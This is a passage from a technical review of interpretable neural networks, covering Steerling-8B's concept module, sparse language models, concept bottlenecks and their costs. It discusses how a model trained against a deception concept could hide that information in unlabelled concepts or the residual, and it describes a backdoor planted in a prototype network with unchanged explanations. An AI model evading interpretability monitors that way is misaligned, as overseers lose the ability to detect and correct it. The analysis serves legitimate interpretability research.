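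Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names unknown concepts after training, from the tokens each one favours. One favours British spellings, and another favours words for "you" in six languages. The unknown concepts scored lower than known ones on a measure of coherence, typically 0.20–0.30 compared with 0.35–0.45, although a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp.

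Naming the unknown concepts this way is post-hoc interpretation. Fixing the list in advance has the advantage that every training run must use the same concepts, but this applies only to the known ones. Another run could learn different unknown concepts.

### Four losses, and true labels early on

Madsen and colleagues trained the transformer and the concept module together on the sum of four losses:

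- The language modelling loss penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the known activations with Atlas's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the module first combines the activations at the chunk's masked tokens into one probability, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ). Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.93, so one confident token is enough.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between û and h − k̂*, where k̂* is the known part computed from the true labels. It trains the unknown concepts to supply what the labels don't explain.
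- The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û. It discourages the unknown concepts from rising and falling together with the known ones.

Atlas recorded only the concepts it found, so a missing label doesn't prove that a concept is absent. The concept loss nevertheless counts every missing label as an absence. If Atlas overlooked a concept, Steerling learns that the passage doesn't contain it.

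The independence loss also has a limit. A low value doesn't show that the two parts carry different information, because covariance detects only linear relationships. Suppose that one number in k̂ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and a number in û is its square. Their covariance is zero, although the first number determines the second. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the contributions to a token's score add up linearly.

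The first version of this loss also did not include the residual, so the residual could repeat what the known concepts encoded. During mid-training, a further 150 billion tokens after the main run, Madsen and colleagues added a second term to discourage this repetition.

At the start of training, the known head can't yet recognise concepts, so the module uses the true labels instead of its predictions. Madsen and colleagues gradually reduced how often it did this, from always to half the time during the main run, then to never by the end of mid-training.

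The true labels also protect against leakage, because they can't carry extra information the way the raven's black-wing score did. Koh and colleagues' independent bottlenecks had this protection throughout training, but Steerling lost it as training went on. The finished Steerling model uses its own activations, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and its developers' main metrics don't include a test for leakage.

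### How far down the constraint reaches

The concept module reads only the final hidden state. The attention and feedforward layers below it have no named units and no limit on their connections. If someone asks Steerling for 17 × 24, the module might attribute the answer partly to a concept such as "arithmetic", but it wouldn't show how the layers below arrived at 408. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

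Steerling has two other tools that help a little. One estimates how much each token in the prompt affected the output, using the mask token as a stand-in for a missing word. This is reasonable because that token appeared constantly in training. The other finds training passages whose representations resemble the output's, although Madsen and colleagues stress that similarity doesn't show that a passage influenced the answer. Neither tool shows the steps between the prompt and the final hidden state.

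The losses put limited pressure on those steps. Madsen and colleagues designed the original reconstruction and independence losses to update only the unknown head. The independence term they added in mid-training acts on the residual, which comes partly from h, so it could change the transformer too. The concept loss trains the transformer to produce a final hidden state from which the known head can predict the labels. Koh and colleagues' ordinary bird network, which learned attributes as a side task, was under similar pressure.

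Switching off parts of the residual also puts some pressure on the transformer to produce hidden states that the concepts can describe. If the concepts describe h badly, the residual is large and losing some of it hurts the prediction. But unknown concepts can reduce the residual as well as known ones, so this pressure doesn't particularly favor the concepts that people named.

The labels don't determine the concept vectors either. The concept loss trains the activation kᵢ, which shows whether the model has recognised a concept, but not the vector Kᵢ, which determines what the concept does to the output. In the main run, the model had to learn those vectors from predicting tokens.

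It is unclear how much all this reshaped the lower layers. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module, but they compared only the losses, and models with similar losses can have very different internals. A better test would be to attach a concept module to an ordinary model and train only the module. Ley and colleagues did this with PRISM and found that the ordinary model's vectors didn't group well around prototypes.

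If a module on a frozen model worked as well as Steerling's, then Steerling's design would mostly add a readable layer to an ordinary computation. If it worked much worse, Steerling's training must have changed the final hidden state, though we would still have to compare the earlier layers separately.

### Four measures of legibility

Madsen and colleagues use four metrics to judge whether the module works:

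- **Concept loss**, on new text, measures how well the known activations match Atlas's labels.
- **Concept independence loss**, also on new text, measures the covariance between the known and unknown parts.
- **Concept contribution** measures how much of a token's score comes from the concept module rather than the residual.
- **Known concept alignment** measures whether a concept's vector favours suitable tokens. A language model sees the concept's name, its description and the tokens it favours most, then rates the match from 1 to 5.

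The formula for concept contribution is

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the earlier example, the contributions were 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, so the metric was (2.0 + 1.5)/4, or 0.875. Suppose k̂ is instead (0.25, 0.25) and û is (2.25, 0.75), with the same residual. The three parts still add up to (3, 1), so the prediction is identical. The contributions are now 0.5, 3.0 and 0.5, and the metric is still 0.875, but the share from concepts with human-chosen names has fallen from 50% to 12.5%.

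Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of the contribution comes from the concept module, so the residual is fairly small by this measure. But the figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction depends on ideas from Atlas's list, though a user would probably assume it does.

The absolute values in the formula can also understate the residual's influence. If the concepts contribute 5.0 and −4.5 and the residual contributes 0.5, half of the total score of 1.0 comes from the residual, yet the concept contribution metric is 0.95. The metric is also computed for one token at a time, but the model's choice depends on differences between tokens' scores. A concept that adds 2.0 to every token's score has no effect on the choice but still counts towards the metric.

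The concept loss is poor evidence that the module recognises concepts, because it averages over all 33,732 of them and nearly all are absent from any given chunk. In one test, the annotator assigned about eight labels per chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a concept loss of about 0.002, the same value that Madsen and colleagues report for Steerling. Guide Labs reports better evidence, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, so the module does seem to recognise them.

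Known concept alignment is more informative. During the main run, no loss directly trained a concept's vector to favour suitable tokens, so a good match suggests that the model learned to use the vector in line with its name. A good match in the finished model is weaker evidence, because mid-training included a loss that rewarded such matches. A vector that favours all the suitable tokens may also contribute little to what the model usually writes.

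### Steering as a causal test

If a concept's vector represents the concept it is named after, adding it to the model's internal state should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues add a scaled copy of the vector at every masked position, in a chosen layer and every layer after it. They adjust the scale so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept.

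Adding the concept vector in earlier layers is a harder test than changing an activation inside the concept module, because it tests whether the rest of the network responds sensibly to the vector. The output layer is linear, so changing an activation in the module always alters the scores by exactly the predicted amount, even if the concept vectors are random.

Suppressing a concept reveals less about whether the model relies on it. The developers subtract the concept's vector in the same layers, but they also lower the scores of the tokens it makes more likely, which would make any language model use those tokens less.

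Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low. They compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt.

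| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After the main run, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the main run, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After 10 billion more tokens, steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| The same, with training for steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final mid-trained model, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

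After the main run, steered text expressed the concept more strongly than prompted text, but prompting scored higher overall because its text was much better written. Part of that lead may be unrelated to control over the topic, since prompted text also scored far higher for quality than text with no steering. The longer prompt perhaps gave the model more to work with.

A more serious problem was that about a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the developers added their vectors. These tended to be rarer concepts. Madsen and colleagues explain that training had not included added concept vectors, so the model had not been trained to respond to them. This can happen because the known head recognises a concept with one set of weights, while the module writes it into the hidden state with a separate vector. Nothing in the main run required the known head to recognise those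 vectors.

They then trained the model to respond. During four short phases of mid-training, they added concept vectors at tokens that expressed the concept and used two new losses:

respond = −log k_c

express = −log(total probability of words typical of concept c)

The respond loss trains the known head to activate the added concept. The express loss trains the model to choose words that are unusually common in passages with that label. Training also includes the usual language modelling loss to keep the text coherent.

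In the runs of 10 billion tokens, this raised the overall score from 1.088 to 1.189. Most of the difference came from better text, since the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244. Ordinary further training had already raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208, so much of its improvement since the main run didn't depend on the steering phases.

The final model scored 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 that prompting achieved before mid-training. Prompting may also have improved after mid-training, but Madsen and colleagues don't give a new score for it. Averages can also hide failures, because some texts might express the concept badly while others are badly written. When the researchers calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, the final model scored 0.963.

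An earlier test covered more concepts but had no comparison with prompting. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) steered Steerling towards 100 concepts, using 20 prompts for each. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The judge was a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and Atlas had used a Mistral model of the same size to write its tags and names. The scores may therefore rest on the same interpretation of each concept as Atlas's tags and names.

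Training a model for steering makes it more useful but makes steering a weaker test of whether the model normally relies on its concept vectors. A model that has learned to write about cooking whenever it receives the cooking vector may still write ordinary recipes without relying on that vector. Espinosa Zarlenga found a similar gap between using supplied concept values and recognising the concepts. The results from before this training are better evidence. They suggest that many vectors already had roughly the right effect, while about a third did not.

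One way to test whether a model relies on a concept is to remove it where the model would normally use it. Sun and colleagues did this with a review classifier by switching off the concept "overpriced". This changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive, and a separate model judged that 79% of those reviews did complain about prices. Nguyen similarly removed a concept about tenancy law from Steerling while the model was writing about a landlord who wouldn't return a deposit. But this is a single example, and Nguyen's scores cover only concepts that were added.

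### The objection to training on concept labels

The LessWrong user simulus argues in *simulus shortform* that Steerling could look interpretable even if its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls the concept loss an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signal people use to check it. This can teach the model to produce the right signal without changing how it behaves.

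Guide Labs answers that the concepts are part of the model's computation. They feed directly into the output layer, so anyone can calculate each concept's effect on each token's score. Guide Labs also argues that editing concepts changes what the model does, rather than adjusting a side channel, because most of the contribution to those scores goes through the concept module.

This answers the narrowest form of the objection. Changing a concept's activation does change the output, and steering shows that many of the vectors also have the expected effect in earlier layers. But the objection is about decisions, and the layers below the module could determine an answer before the module expresses it in concepts. The exact split can't rule this out, because any set of vectors would give an exact split. The two ways of splitting the vector (3, 1) assign very different roles to the known concepts,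 although the model and its answer are the same in both.

Sun and colleagues' results show that concept units can be accurate while giving a developer only weak control over the output. On DBpedia, their units were over 99% accurate whether steering worked 76% of the time or 21%. A developer therefore has to test accuracy and control separately.

However, the comparison with a forbidden technique seems too harsh for Steerling's original training. The danger is greatest when training penalises a model for what a monitor detects, because the model can then reduce the penalty by hiding it. Steerling's concept loss rewards the model for recognising what a passage is about, so hiding the topic would increase the loss. The more likely failure is that the model recognises the topic correctly but uses other information to choose its words.

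That could change if developers start rewarding or punishing the model for the concepts it uses, which Madsen and colleagues suggest as future work. Suppose training penalised the model for using a known concept for deception. The model could lower the penalty by becoming less deceptive, or by moving the same information into unknown concepts or the residual. If the information moved into unknown concepts, the concept contribution could stay at 0.875, so the change wouldn't show up in that metric.

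All the results for Steerling come from its developer, Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in showing that the concepts work because its product Clarity is built on the model. Guide Labs has released the base model's weights, so outside researchers can run the most useful missing tests. They could measure the contribution of the known concepts alone, and remove individual concepts to see whether the model's answers change as expected from each concept's name.

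## Whether constrained networks behave differently from ordinary ones

Researchers have to compare models' answers, preferably on inputs unlike the training data, to tell whether a constraint changes behaviour. Comparing total losses, as Madsen and colleagues did for Steerling, can't show this. So far, sparse language models seem to make much the same mistakes as dense ones. Concept bottlenecks sometimes make different mistakes from ordinary networks, but they also learn from extra labels, which may be the cause.

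### The same tokens are hard for both

Gao and colleagues measured the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens of Python code. The losses were strongly correlated, so a token that was hard for one model was usually hard for the other. Some of this agreement comes from the code itself. Any competent model will predict `np` after `import numpy as`, but no model can reliably predict what a programmer will call a new variable. A comparison between two dense models with different random starting points therefore serves as a baseline. Their losses were correlated about as strongly, so by this measure making the weights sparse changed the pattern of errors about as much as changing the random seed did.

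This measure misses some differences between models. The loss on a token depends only on the probability the model gave to that token. If the correct token is `]` and two models each give it a probability of 20%, both have a loss of 1.61, even if one gives its highest probability to `]]` and the other to a comma. Most tokens also come from ordinary code, so unusual inputs barely affect the correlation. Gao and colleagues call the result preliminary.

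### Long lists mislead both

The bracket-counting circuit gave Gao and colleagues an unusual input to try, because it implied that the sparse model would fail on long nested lists. The circuit averages its bracket detector over the n tokens so far, which gives

(number of opening brackets) / n

The task requires a count of brackets, but the circuit uses an average, which shrinks as the list gets longer. In the earlier example, the model wrote `]]` after two brackets in 10 tokens, an average of 0.2. If the list continues with numbers, the average falls to 0.1 after 20 tokens, and the model wrongly writes `]`. A flat list with one bracket in 10 tokens also gives 0.1. The later layers of the circuit receive only the average, so they can't tell the two lists apart.

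Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar capability also fail on long lists, so the weakness isn't limited to models with sparse weights. This is more informative than the correlation between losses, because the prediction came from reading a sparse model and held for dense models that nobody had read. It doesn't prove that the dense models average over brackets in the same way, since attention shares add up to 1 in every such model, and the signal from a few brackets could fade for other reasons. A stronger test would be the circuit's other prediction, that a stray bracket in a comment makes the model write `]]` after a flat list. If dense models also made that error, it would be harder to explain without averaging.

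### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the internals of the two kinds of model. They took a dense model that they had already trained, then trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate between the two models' activations. There is a bridge before each attention layer and each feedforward layer. It has an encoder f and a decoder g:

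f(h_dense) ≈ h_sparse, g(h_sparse) ≈ h_dense

Both are linear maps, except that the encoder also sets all but the largest values to zero. Besides the usual next-token loss, training uses three others:

1. One penalises errors in translation, in both directions.
2. The second runs the dense model as far as one bridge, translates its activations and finishes in the sparse model. It penalises any difference between the final predictions and the dense model's own.
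3. The third does the same but starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

A four-layer model has eight sublayers, four attention and four feedforward, so there are 256 ways to mix sparse and dense ones. Training covers only the mixtures that switch between sparse and dense once.

If the bridges work, changing a readable channel in the sparse model should show how to change the dense model. In the first experiment, the researchers chose a channel that distinguishes double quotes from single ones. Suppose the channel is 1 for double quotes and −1 for single ones, and the decoder's weights for it are (0.3, 0, −0.1). Switching from double to single changes the channel by −2, so the researchers would add (−0.6, 0, 0.2) to the dense model's activations. When they gave the dense model a double-quoted string and applied such a change at increasing strength, its probability of closing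 the string with a single quote rose steeply.

The second experiment used another sparse model bridged to the same dense one. The model should write a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. One channel in the sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines that began with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

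These results are weaker evidence of similarity than the shared failure on long lists. Training rewarded the bridged sparse model for matching the dense one, so the match shows that a sparse model can learn to mirror a dense one. A sparse model trained alone might have stored the quote type differently. Any dense model that closes strings correctly must encode the quote type somewhere, so it isn't surprising that some direction changes it. For a stronger test, researchers could train the two models separately, freeze both, and fit only the bridges.

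### Birds on the wrong background

The best-known evidence of different behaviour comes from Koh and colleagues, who cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. During training, each species had its own kind of scene, so robins might always appear against the sky. For the test, the researchers shuffled the scenes, so robins might appear on grass instead. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the three kinds of bottleneck misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. On the original photographs, the ordinary network made fewer errors than any of the bottlenecks.

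Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal to species sharing concepts. If robins always appear against the sky, the sky is a perfect clue to the species. But black-winged species appear against many scenes, so no single scene is a good clue to black wings. The protection was only partial, as the bottlenecks got about 7% of the attributes wrong, or roughly eight per bird, compared with three or four on the original photographs. A network can still recognise the scene, infer the species and fill in that species' attributes. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a network more robust.

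*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) found a similar pattern when it trained networks on birds whose background colour was correlated with their species, then weakened the correlation for the test. The table shows accuracy in both studies, including the second study's figures for celebrity faces.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Joint bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
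| Birds, scenes shuffled | 37.3% | 51.8% |
| Birds, colours as in training | 86.9% | 83.6% |
| Birds, colour correlation weakened | 27.7% | 32.9% |
| Faces, as in training | 96.5% | 94.7% |
| Faces, correlation weakened | 76.3% | 80.1% |

In each test, the bottleneck was less accurate on familiar data and more accurate on shifted data. With coloured backgrounds, though, its advantage on birds was about five percentage points, while both networks' accuracy fell by more than 50 points. The tests also measure only accuracy, not calibration (whether a network that is 90% confident is right 90% of the time), so a bottleneck could make fewer errors on new backgrounds and still be far too confident.

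*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* suggests that correcting concepts by hand could help greatly when the data have shifted and nobody has labelled new examples. But Espinosa Zarlenga notes that leakage may make corrections much less effective after a shift. A leaky concept vector still carries information about the background when someone corrects the concept, and that information is now misleading.

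### Shortcuts on the concept list

A bottleneck can also learn a shortcut openly, if the list of concepts contains it. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and the hard cases are the exceptions. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gave bottlenecks concepts for both the birds and the backgrounds, and the bottlenecks relied on the backgrounds. Keeping only the bird concepts and retraining a linear bottleneck raised its performance on the worst groups by about 0.13. Keeping only the background concepts lowered that performance by about 0.08 to 0.11, while accuracy on the groups common in training barely changed.

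Here the structure let people see and remove the shortcut, though it didn't prevent it. Removal required retraining. In the paper's design, deleting the background weights without retraining improved the results for landbirds on water by 0.40 but reduced those for waterbirds on water by 0.53.

This repair works only if the shortcut corresponds to one of the named concepts. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) points out that shortcuts can also form inside the layer that recognises the concepts, where they stay hidden. If the unit for webbed feet has learned to respond to water, deleting every background concept will not remove that shortcut.

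### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, chosen to do the most damage to the network's answer. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked bottlenecks and ordinary networks with the same layers. On bird images, the ordinary network was more accurate under the weakest attacks. But when each pixel value could change by up to 0.005, the sequential bottleneck was more accurate than the ordinary network by 10.7 percentage points and the joint bottleneck by 9.0.

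The bottleneck lost its advantage after the researchers trained all the networks on attacked images, a standard defence. The ordinary network was then about 9% ahead on birds and also did better against two other kinds of attack.

Rasheed and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect bottlenecks to be more robust. They measure vulnerability by how quickly the output changes with the input, and argue that this rate should be smaller in a bottleneck because the concepts filter out irrelevant detail. By the chain rule, the rate is the product of the rates of the network's two parts. But they divide their ordinary network into the same two parts, so the formula applies equally to both networks. They only assume that the product is smaller for the bottleneck, and leakage gives a reason to doubt it.

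Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion, finding that attacks can easily disturb the predicted concepts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that such studies disagree because they use different tests. The team compared an ordinary classifier with a concept bottleneck built on the same kind of pretrained image network. They made their test pictures with an image generator, so they could change a picture by nudging the random numbers that produced it or by flipping attributes such as wing colour. They used only pictures on which the two classifiers initially agreed, then counted how often each classifier changed its answer.

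| Change to a generated bird | Ordinary classifier | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nudge | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Largest nudge | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| One attribute flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Five attributes flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Ten attributes flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck changed its answer slightly more often in every row, but only the difference for five attributes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a second dataset, with ten very different categories, neither classifier changed its answer more than about 6% of the time. Under deliberate attacks on the bird data, the bottleneck was more robust when the attack changed the generator's random numbers and less robust when it changed the attributes.

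A changed answer isn't always a mistake in this test, because a bird with five different attributes may belong to another species. The bottleneck was also a type added to a frozen network after training, so the study can't show whether training with a constraint would have produced more robust features.

Attacks can also create a mismatch between a prototype network's behaviour and its explanations. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) attacked an early prototype network for handwritten digits and found that an altered 2 was closest to a prototype of a 0. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with similar patches from photographs of cars, and the classifier still identified 85% of the birds. The network only needs vectors that separate the species, regardless of which pictures they came from.

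Baniecki and Biecek also planted a backdoor in a prototype network that diagnoses skin lesions, by interfering with its training. A small mark on the image then changed the diagnosis from benign to malignant. In one version of the attack, the explanation looked the same as it had without the mark. A prototype layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation will reveal unusual behaviour.

### The effect of extra labels

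In most of these comparisons, the bottlenecks had extra information as well as a different structure. Koh and colleagues gave them 112 attributes for each of 200 species, a table of 22,400 facts that the ordinary network never received. The table shows which species share features, and Koh and colleagues think this sharing made the bottlenecks more robust to new backgrounds.

Separating the two causes requires a network that learns the attributes but doesn't have to use them for its answer. Koh and colleagues trained one for their accuracy tests. On the knee task, it achieved about 70% of the joint bottleneck's improvement over the ordinary network, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. On the original bird photographs, it did better than any bottleneck.

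The changed-background test didn't include the side-task network, so its results can't show whether the labels or the bottleneck reduced the errors. There is some indirect evidence that the labels did. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports 58.4% accuracy on the same test, compared with 51.8% for the best of Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks. *Measuring What Matters* found that an energy-based design predicted its answers from the image without using the concepts. If the network in the 2024 paper also did this, the most robust network was one that could bypass its concepts. Training the side-task network on the shuffled scenes would be a much better test.

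Debole and colleagues trained concept bottlenecks on the same list of concepts, some with experts' labels and others with labels from a vision-language model. Replacing the experts' labels could substantially reduce the quality of the learned concepts, even though the networks still had to make their predictions through those concepts. The structure alone evidently doesn't determine what a bottleneck learns.

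Sparse language models and ProtoPNet don't have this problem, because they learn from the same labels as their ordinary counterparts. Comparing sparse and dense models is therefore cleaner than most comparisons involving concept bottlenecks.

### Comparing representations directly

Few studies compare the representations of matched networks with and without a constraint. Koh and colleagues came close to this with their probes. On the knee data, the correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for the bottlenecks and 0.72 for the best linear probe on the ordinary network. But only the bottlenecks had trained on concept labels, so this difference too may be an effect of the labels. Almudévar and colleagues measured unlisted information, and Ley and colleagues tested PRISM. Both studies are more direct, and both found that a constraint could change what a layer encodes.

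Another option is a similarity index. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposes one called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It measures whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar to each other. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

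where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating the activations of either network doesn't change the result. A constraint that only rotated existing features onto readable units would therefore score 1, while one that made the network learn different features would usually score less.

Two ordinary networks with different random starting points don't score exactly 1 on CKA, so the score between a constrained and an ordinary network would need to be compared with the score between two ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues used this kind of baseline for token losses. Even networks with a high score could behave differently, because CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. A shortcut might take up a direction with little variation and still determine the answer when the background changes.

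## What the constraints cost in capability

Comparing a constrained network with an ordinary one at equal loss doesn't show how much more work it took to get the constrained one to that loss. Researchers disagree about how large this disadvantage has to be. Rudin argues that a readable model need not lose much accuracy, because many models usually perform about as well as the best one and some of them are probably simple. The opposing view is that if ordinary networks are capable partly because of superposition, meaning that they store more features than they have units, then forbidding it must reduce what a network of a given size can do.

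Both views could be right, because Rudin's argument is about whether a good readable model exists and the capacity argument is about how big that model would have to be.

### What superposition adds

In the triangle of city names, dates and code, overlap let two units store three features. In theory, the gain can be far larger. Mack and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Adler and Shavit, whose upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors and suggest that an optimally trained dense feedforward layer of width d can compute with up to about d² features. The true number could be smaller by a factor that grows slowly with d. For a layer of width 1,000, d² is a million, and dividing by log₂ d would leave about 100,000, compared with 1,000 if every feature had its own unit.

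This result shows what is possible, but it doesn't show that trained networks come close to the limit. Researchers using a sparse autoencoder reported 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, but Mack and colleagues point out that such features may partly reflect the autoencoder.

The result also doesn't mean that a readable network needs many more weights. A dense layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, or about one per feature at the limit of superposition. Suppose a readable layer has a million inputs, a million outputs and ten connections per output. It has only ten million nonzero weights, but its weight matrix has a trillion entries. A computer that multiplies every entry does a million times as much work as it would for the dense layer. Forbidding superposition therefore requires wider layers, which need more compute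 unless the computer can skip the zeros.

Korznikov and colleagues measured the cost in width with their 35 small language models. They varied M, the width of the feedforward layers in multiples of 256 neurons, and K, the number of neurons that may be active for each token. The final loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

According to this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. Matching a dense model, which has no limit on active neurons, took more width. The most closely studied model, with 8 of 8,192 neurons active, was eight times as wide as the dense model with the same loss. It has to compute all 8,192 neurons to select the eight that contribute to each output.

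Developers can't widen the layers indefinitely either. At twice that width, 22.9% of the neurons almost never fired, up from 3.5%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts designs, which run only a few blocks of a very wide layer for each token, could keep the computation manageable. That may be true, but their evidence comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories.

### The frontier for sparse weights

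Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off more fully. They scored each model on its loss on Python code and on the average number of edges in its circuits. Lower is better for both. When they kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits shrank but the loss rose. Wider models had a better trade-off, and both scores improved when the total number of weights grew while the number of nonzero weights stayed the same.

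Widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed helps because training chooses where those weights go as well as how large they are. Four nonzero weights can be arranged in 1,820 ways in a 4 × 4 matrix and in 635,376 ways in an 8 × 8 one. The wider network can therefore compute more functions with the same number of connections, and there are fewer connections to trace per neuron.

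Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Adding a mild limit on activations to sparse weights improved the trade-off, but a severe limit made it worse again.

A readable model can match the loss of a dense one, as Rudin would expect, at least for small models of Python code. But Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense one. They expect that sparse models will probably never be as capable as the best dense ones. Barez and colleagues, surveying the field in November 2026, still describe the extra compute as substantial.

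### Why hardware makes this hard to fix

Sparse models have few connections, but graphics processors (GPUs) still spend computation on the missing ones. GPUs get most of their speed from Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply large dense blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 at a time. In the models of Gao and colleagues, the nonzero weights can be anywhere. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights on average. The GPU can't skip the block, so it multiplies more than 32,000 zeros too.

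There are other ways to run a sparse model, but each has a drawback:

- A GPU's general-purpose cores can handle scattered weights, but they are much slower. On Nvidia's H100, they manage about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. Gao and colleagues found them faster than the Tensor Cores only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero.
- Tensor Cores can skip some zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and in practice the gain was usually smaller.
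- A chip built for sparse models would have to carry each weight separately to the circuit that multiplies it. The wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

The H100 figures give a rough idea of what better software could achieve. If we ignore the time needed to move data, a model with one weight in 1,000 nonzero could run about 60 times faster on the general-purpose cores than on Tensor Cores that also multiply all the zeros. It would still be about 16 times slower than a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights.

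Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. The optimiser has to compute updates and store running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and the network usually isn't fully sparse until halfway through training. Gao and colleagues think further research could solve these training problems, but they think sparse multiplications can't ever become as efficient as dense ones.

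Sparse weights can sometimes reduce the arithmetic needed for training. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studies language models made sparse for efficiency rather than readability and trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. At the sparsity level that saved the most compute, they matched the accuracy of dense models with roughly 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. Much of this reduction could disappear on hardware that multiplies the zeros anyway, and the same sparsity level may not make circuits readable. Still, the result suggests that zeros are not harmful in themselves, and that much of the penalty for readable models comes from extreme sparsity and unsuitable hardware.

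### The scaling study behind Steerling

Madsen and colleagues are far more optimistic about concept modules. They argue that adding one reduces capability by a small amount that stays the same as models get larger.

They compared four families of models: ordinary next-token predictors, diffusion models like Steerling, and a version of each with the concept module. The networks without the module ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each compute budget, they trained four to six sizes and gave the smaller models more text, so that every model used about the same compute. They then estimated which size would have the lowest loss. Repeating this at four budgets showed how the best loss L* falls as compute C grows:

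L*(C) = a × C^α

An exponent α of −0.060 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 0.87. They also fitted a second formula to each family, with P parameters and D training tokens:

L(P, D) = L_∞ + A/P^α′ + B/D^β

L_∞ is the loss floor, which the model would approach with unlimited parameters and data. The other constants describe how quickly it gets there.

| Family | Exponent α | Loss floor | 90% interval for the floor |
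|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.857 | 1.522 to 1.928 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 | 0.490 to 1.587 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.658 | 1.950 to 2.839 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 | 0.137 to 2.471 |

If two model families have different exponents, the gap between their losses changes with scale. Taken literally, the exponents mean that models with concepts improve faster than ordinary ones and eventually overtake them.

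The loss floors are just as implausible. In both pairs, the estimated floor is about 0.7 lower with the module, which would mean that a constraint meant for readability made text fundamentally easier to predict. But with the residual, the output layer receives the same hidden state as it would without the module, so an unlimited ordinary network should be able to do at least as well. The intervals overlap within each pair, so the experiment can't locate the floors precisely enough to show that the module lowers them.

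Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper exponents to the module's large share of the parameters in small models. Every model has the same list of 33,732 named concepts, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, whose networks have only 10 million parameters of their own. Those models use their parameters inefficiently and have unusually high losses, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper. The module's share falls to about 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter network and 4% for Steerling. This explanation is probably right, but it means the exponents mix the effect of readability with the effect of the module's shrinking share. We can't tell from them how readability affects performance as models grow once the module is small.

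The share shrinks only because the list of concepts stays the same length. Madsen and colleagues hope eventually to use millions of concepts. Each named concept in Steerling needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers. Unless the developers compressed the vectors, a million concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now.

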